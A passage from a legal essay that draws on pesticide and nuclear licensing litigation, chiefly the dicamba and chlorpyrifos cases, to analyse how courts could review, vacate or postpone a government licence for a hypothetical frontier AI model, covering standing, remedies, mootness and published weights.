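Whether a court could review the refusal would depend on the statute. The APA gives people a right to petition for the repeal of a rule, but a licence is not a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that courts can review the denial of a petition for a new rule, although very deferentially. A refusal to revoke a licence looks more like a decision not to enforce, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts presume they cannot review those decisions. Anyone may ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to suspend or revoke a reactor's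 licence, but in 1989 the D.C. Circuit applied *Chaney* and held that it could not review the commission's refusal of such a request.

Standing may be a problem too. In *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight*, Savitz argues that courts wrongly apply the usual strict standing test to people challenging an agency's denial of their petition about a rule. Savitz thinks the denial is a decision about the petitioner, who should have standing almost automatically, and that a petition may be the only remedy when the facts have changed since the agency made the rule. A petitioner who won in court would only make the agency start a new process. If courts extended this argument to licences, even the resident of Dayton could challenge the denial of a petition, but *Lujan* makes that unlikely.

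The law on pesticide residues in food offers a better model for AI. It lets anyone petition the EPA to revoke the limits that allow a pesticide on crops, requires the agency to revoke or change a limit that is not safe, and allows a court to review a denial. Two environmental groups filed such a petition in 2007 against chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's brains. The EPA took so long that in 2015 the Ninth Circuit ordered it to answer. The agency then denied the petition, and in 2021 the same court ordered it to revoke the limits or make them safe.

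The EPA revoked all the limits, and farm groups sued. In 2023 another appeals court cancelled the revocation because the agency had not properly considered keeping the limits for 11 crops on which its own scientists thought the insecticide might be safe. Model M's developer could likewise use the agency's record to challenge a revocation. The APA would also normally require Commerce to give the developer written notice and a chance to fix the problem before starting revocation proceedings, unless public safety required otherwise.

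A frontier model would be obsolete long before a dispute like the one over chlorpyrifos ended. An AI statute would therefore need to give the agency only weeks to answer a petition, and to treat silence after that as a refusal that a court can review.

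## The dicamba rulings: an approval overturned, and what followed

In 2020 and again in 2024, opponents of the weedkiller dicamba persuaded a federal court to overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of it. The agency approved dicamba again both times, and in February 2026 the opponents sued again.

Dicamba harms many crops and can drift a mile or more, so for fifty years farmers had used it mostly before planting. Monsanto then developed soybeans and cotton that tolerate it, so farmers could spray it over growing plants. In 2016 the EPA gave three products a two-year approval for this use, predicting that the restrictions on their labels would "eliminate any offsite exposures". In 2017, the first season, drifting dicamba damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans. The agency tightened the restrictions, and in October 2018 it renewed the approval for two more years.

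### Three risks understated and three ignored

A farm coalition and three environmental groups challenged the renewal in the Ninth Circuit and won. Judge William Fletcher wrote the court's opinion in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020).

Under the pesticide statute, "any person who will be adversely affected" by an approval can petition an appeals court within 60 days if they were a party to the agency's proceedings. Fletcher did not discuss standing separately, and it would have been hard to dispute. A farmer who lost soybeans last summer and whose neighbours plan to spray again does not have to predict a new kind of harm. Dicamba damage is also easy to recognise, because the leaves curl into cups, whereas the dentist would have more trouble proving which model a hacker had used.

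The statute allows such a petition only after a "public hearing", but the Ninth Circuit counts a written comment period as one. In the nuclear waste case, by contrast, commenting did not make Texas a party. An AI statute could prevent disputes over this by stating that anyone who comments becomes a party.

Under the pesticide statute, the court had to uphold the approval if "substantial evidence" supported it, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. The APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test also covers faults unrelated to evidence, such as relying on a forbidden factor. On questions of fact, the two tests are nearly the same, as Scalia, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1984. The bigger difference was that the pesticide statute expressly required the EPA to weigh economic and social costs.

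Fletcher found six faults. The EPA had understated the first three risks in this table and ignored the other three.

| Risk | What the EPA did | What it had in its files |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of spraying | Used Monsanto's forecast of 40 million acres of tolerant soybeans | Figures suggesting as many as 50 million |
| Unreported damage | Said complaints might overstate or understate it | An Indiana official's estimate that one affected farmer in ten complained; only Monsanto suggested overstatement |
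| Extent of the damage | Called it "potential" and gave no estimate | The 3.6 million acre figure, which one of its own officials had repeated |
| Farmers breaking the label's rules | Did not mention it | A calculation that farmers at one Indiana site could have sprayed legally for only 47 hours in June 2018 |
| Pressure to buy tolerant seed | Did not mention it | Reports that farmers were switching to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying |
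| Conflict between neighbours | Did not mention it | Accounts of feuds in farming towns, where one argument over dicamba had ended in a fatal shooting |

The challengers could rely on evidence in the EPA's own files that contradicted the agency, so they did not need better science of their own. The EPA's error over labels would help the dentist most. If Commerce calls Model M's risk small because the developer must block attackers within an hour, it has to consider whether the developer will manage that. Its decision would be hard to defend if its files showed that the developer had taken two days to block attackers with its previous model.

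### The rest of the growing season

Fletcher cancelled the approvals on 3 June 2020, after farmers had bought seed and weedkiller for the year. He acknowledged that they were in difficulty "through no fault of their own". Five days later the EPA issued an order letting them use their existing dicamba until 31 July.

The challengers asked the court to stop the spraying and hold the agency in contempt. The EPA replied that cancelling a pesticide's approval makes it illegal to sell but does not control its use, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *EPA defends decision allowing farmers to use banned dicamba herbicides* (2020). The judges denied the motion on 19 June. BASF, which made one of the three products, asked them to recall their ruling, and they refused that request too, Brownfield Ag News reported.

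Vacatur removes a permission, and the statute determines what then becomes illegal. If an AI law banned only the "release" of an unlicensed model, Model M's developer might argue that it could keep serving customers who had signed up before the ruling. That argument would be much weaker if the law banned "making available" an unlicensed model.

### Approved, cancelled and approved again

In October 2020, less than five months after losing in court, the EPA approved dicamba for another five years. It more than doubled the usual downwind buffer, set earlier cutoff dates for spraying and required an additive to reduce evaporation. The agency believed the new restrictions would resolve the Ninth Circuit's objections, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

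But the EPA had not asked for public comments on the new approvals, which the statute requires for a new use. The EPA said the use was not new, because a similar product called Tavium was still on the market. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), Judge David Bury of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona rejected that argument, because the EPA had approved Tavium based on its similarity to the products whose approvals the Ninth Circuit had since cancelled. Bury cancelled the new approvals without deciding whether the agency's reasoning was arbitrary.

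To choose a remedy, Bury considered whether the EPA would probably grant the same approvals after hearing from affected farmers. He relied partly on a 2021 report in which the agency found no change in the number, severity or geographic extent of damage reports. The EPA wrote it after granting the approvals, but Bury held that the record rule did not stop him from using it for this purpose. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability a month after Commerce licensed Model M, the dentist might likewise use the discovery to persuade the judge not to leave the licence in force.

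The EPA again let farmers use some existing stocks, this time for the 2024 season, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *Court Vacates Over-The-Top Dicamba Registration; EPA Issues Existing Stocks Order* (2024). On 6 February 2026, after taking comments, the agency approved spraying dicamba over crops for two more seasons. It halved the maximum dose and promised further review (EPA, 2026). The challengers replied that the approval was in many ways more permissive than earlier ones because it dropped a June cut-off date and a 100-foot buffer for endangered species (National Family Farm Coalition, 2026).

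The groups petitioned the Ninth Circuit two weeks after the approval (National Family Farm Coalition, *Petition for Review*, 2026). Soybean growers filed their own petition, which the EPA has posted, in the Eighth Circuit, arguing that the restrictions were arbitrary. In *Lawsuit filed to halt dicamba use* (Hightower, 2026), the lawyer Brigit Rollins doubted that the Ninth Circuit would rule during the growing season, because the EPA's brief was not due until June. There seems to have been no ruling since.

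In September the challengers published records showing that the EPA had offered Bayer, Monsanto's owner, a choice of restrictions. The final restrictions closely resembled the ones Bayer picked, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026). An agency may consult an applicant, but it must still explain why the result is safe enough.

Two court victories have therefore kept farmers from spraying dicamba over their crops for only one full season, 2025. The victories also made the EPA add restrictions and take comments. If the Ninth Circuit finds the EPA's latest explanation adequate, the approval will stand. Likewise, if the dentist won, Commerce could license Model M again with better reasons, and she could lose her next case.

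### When a court leaves an unlawful approval in force

*Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the leading case on returning a decision to the agency without cancelling it, concerned an annual fee charged by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission exempted non-profit educational institutions, partly because they could not pass the fee on to customers. Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, said it couldn't either, and the commission did not properly explain why it treated the company differently.

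The D.C. Circuit left the fee in place anyway. It weighed how serious the fault was, and so how much doubt it cast on the agency's choice, against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. The commission might well be able to justify the fee, and if it had to refund the money, it might never get it back.

The Ninth Circuit also considers whether cancelling an approval would harm the environment. In 2022 it found that the EPA had unlawfully expanded the use of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that can harm bees. It left the approval in force, partly because farmers might have switched to more harmful insecticides, but gave the agency 180 days to comply with the Endangered Species Act. Judge Eric Miller would have cancelled the approval because he thought the court could not be confident that the EPA would reach the same decision once it understood the risks better.

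A judge might leave Model M's licence in force if Commerce had merely said too little about why it rejected a staged release, but would be much less likely to do so if Commerce had ignored misuse altogether. The developer would also argue that hospitals and businesses relied on the model. That argument gets stronger the longer a case lasts, and Bury thought it gave the EPA an unfair advantage.

The dentist could reply that customers can switch to another model, as Bury found that farmers could switch to another weedkiller. But she also needs to show that withdrawing Model M would make her safer. Her best evidence would be that other models are just as useful to hospitals but worse at breaking into servers. The developer might answer that its customers would move to a model with weaker safeguards, and cite the sulfoxaflor case.

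### Injunctions, and relief for everyone else

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a trial judge had already ruled for the alfalfa farmers. He had cancelled the government's decision to lift its restrictions on genetically modified alfalfa because officials had not prepared a full environmental study. He had also banned almost all new planting and forbidden the government to allow even limited planting until it finished the study.

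The Supreme Court reversed the two bans by seven votes to one. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that she would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that neither the balance of hardships nor the public interest counts against granting it. If cancelling the decision is enough to protect her, the court should not add an injunction. The government completed the study, lifted the restrictions again in 2011, and won the next lawsuit.

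A judge who cancelled Model M's licence would not normally need to order the developer to withdraw the model, because the licensing statute would already prohibit an unlicensed release. She also should not stop Commerce from granting a narrower licence in the meantime, perhaps only for security firms.

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had probably not given federal courts the power to issue injunctions protecting people who had not sued. Justice Barrett based this on the remedies English courts could grant in 1789, when Congress created the federal courts. She said in a footnote that the Court was not deciding whether the APA lets courts vacate agency action.

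Barrett accepted that an order can benefit other people if the plaintiff can't get complete relief otherwise. If someone sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night, the court has to make the neighbour turn it down, which benefits the whole street. The dentist's case is similar, since a court can't protect her practice from hackers using Model M without protecting others too. Justice Kavanaugh had gone further in *Corner Post*, writing that without vacatur, people whom a rule doesn't regulate could often get no relief. Congress could settle the matter by letting courts "set aside" a model's licence "in whole or in part", as the pesticide statute does for pesticide approvals.

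### Stopping a release before the case ends

A plaintiff who asks a court to postpone a licence under section 705 of the APA has to show that she will probably win and will suffer irreparable harm without the postponement. The judge then considers the harm to the other side and the public interest.

The dentist's security bills may not count as irreparable harm, because courts usually don't treat financial loss that way. They sometimes make an exception when the plaintiff could never recover the money, and she can't get damages under the APA. The theft of her patients' records would be a better argument, since nobody could make them private again.

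A court might also act too late, because the developer could release Model M an hour after getting its licence. Judges disagree about whether they can "postpone" a decision that has already taken effect. In 2023 the Texas judge in the mifepristone case used section 705 to suspend an approval more than twenty years old, but the Supreme Court put his order on hold. Congress could avoid the problem by making each licence take effect two weeks after Commerce publishes it.

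### Lawsuits that outlast the model

The 2020 dicamba ruling came almost 17 months after the challengers filed their petition, even though the court had expedited the case, and by then the approval had only about half a year left. The Arizona case took more than three years. Even the TikTok law challenge, which Congress sent straight to an appeals court, took about eight months to reach a final ruling.

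AI companies release new versions much faster. Commerce restricted Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November the company had a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reported. If Model M's developer released a new version every two months, it would release eight more before a case as long as the 2020 one ended.

A court must dismiss a case as moot if it can no longer give the plaintiff any relief. This happened in the first dicamba suit. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments about the 2016 approval in August 2018, but the EPA replaced that approval in October, before the judges had ruled, and the challengers had to start again. If the developer retired Model M and gave up its licence, the dentist's case would probably be dismissed as moot too, because the court would have no approval left to overturn and could not award damages under the APA.

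Courts make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short-lived to litigate fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. The dentist should meet the first condition, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that two years was too short.

The dicamba challengers failed the second condition because, the Ninth Circuit said, they could not expect to face the 2016 decision again. That was literally true, but the EPA had just approved the same products for the same use, and it did so again in 2020. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied this condition less strictly. In 1993 it let contractors keep challenging a city's rule after the city replaced it with a similar one. In 2007 it said a repeated dispute need not match the old one in every detail.

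The dentist should therefore include an objection that will also apply to the next licence. If she argues only that Commerce misread Model M's results on 50 test networks, her case may end once the model is gone. If she also argues that Commerce never checks developers' tests, and Commerce is about to license a successor on the same basis, her case is much more likely to continue. She could also ask to add the successor's licence to her lawsuit.

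### A service that can stop and a file that cannot come back

Most customers use a frontier model as a hosted service. They send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If Model M is hosted, cancelling its licence could remove the threat the dentist complains about, at least until Commerce licenses it again.

If the developer has published the weights, cancelling the licence could end official downloads and might persuade cloud companies to stop offering the model, but it would not erase copies that people already had. Those copies can last indefinitely, unlike the farmers' stocks of dicamba, which eventually ran out.

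This could defeat the dentist's standing if the weights were already public when she sued. She must show that a ruling would probably reduce her risk, and the hackers she fears are the least likely to delete their copies. She could cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where slowing the damage was enough for standing, and offer evidence that few criminals can afford to run Model M themselves. That argument would be stronger in the first days after publication than a year later.

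If the developer publishes the weights during the lawsuit, the court would have to decide whether the case is moot. In 1992 the Supreme Court let the Church of Scientology continue a dispute over tapes that tax officials had already obtained. A court could not undo the officials' access, but the case was not moot because it could still grant a partial remedy by ordering them to destroy or return their copies. The dentist could make a similar argument about official downloads, but a judge could not order thousands of unknown people to delete the weights.

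She would therefore need an order under section 705 before the developer published the weights. It would be easier to argue that the harm was irreparable than with a hosted model, and the developer would lose only time if the judge later ruled in its favour. If publishing weights required a separate licence that took effect after a delay, she would have a chance to ask for the order.
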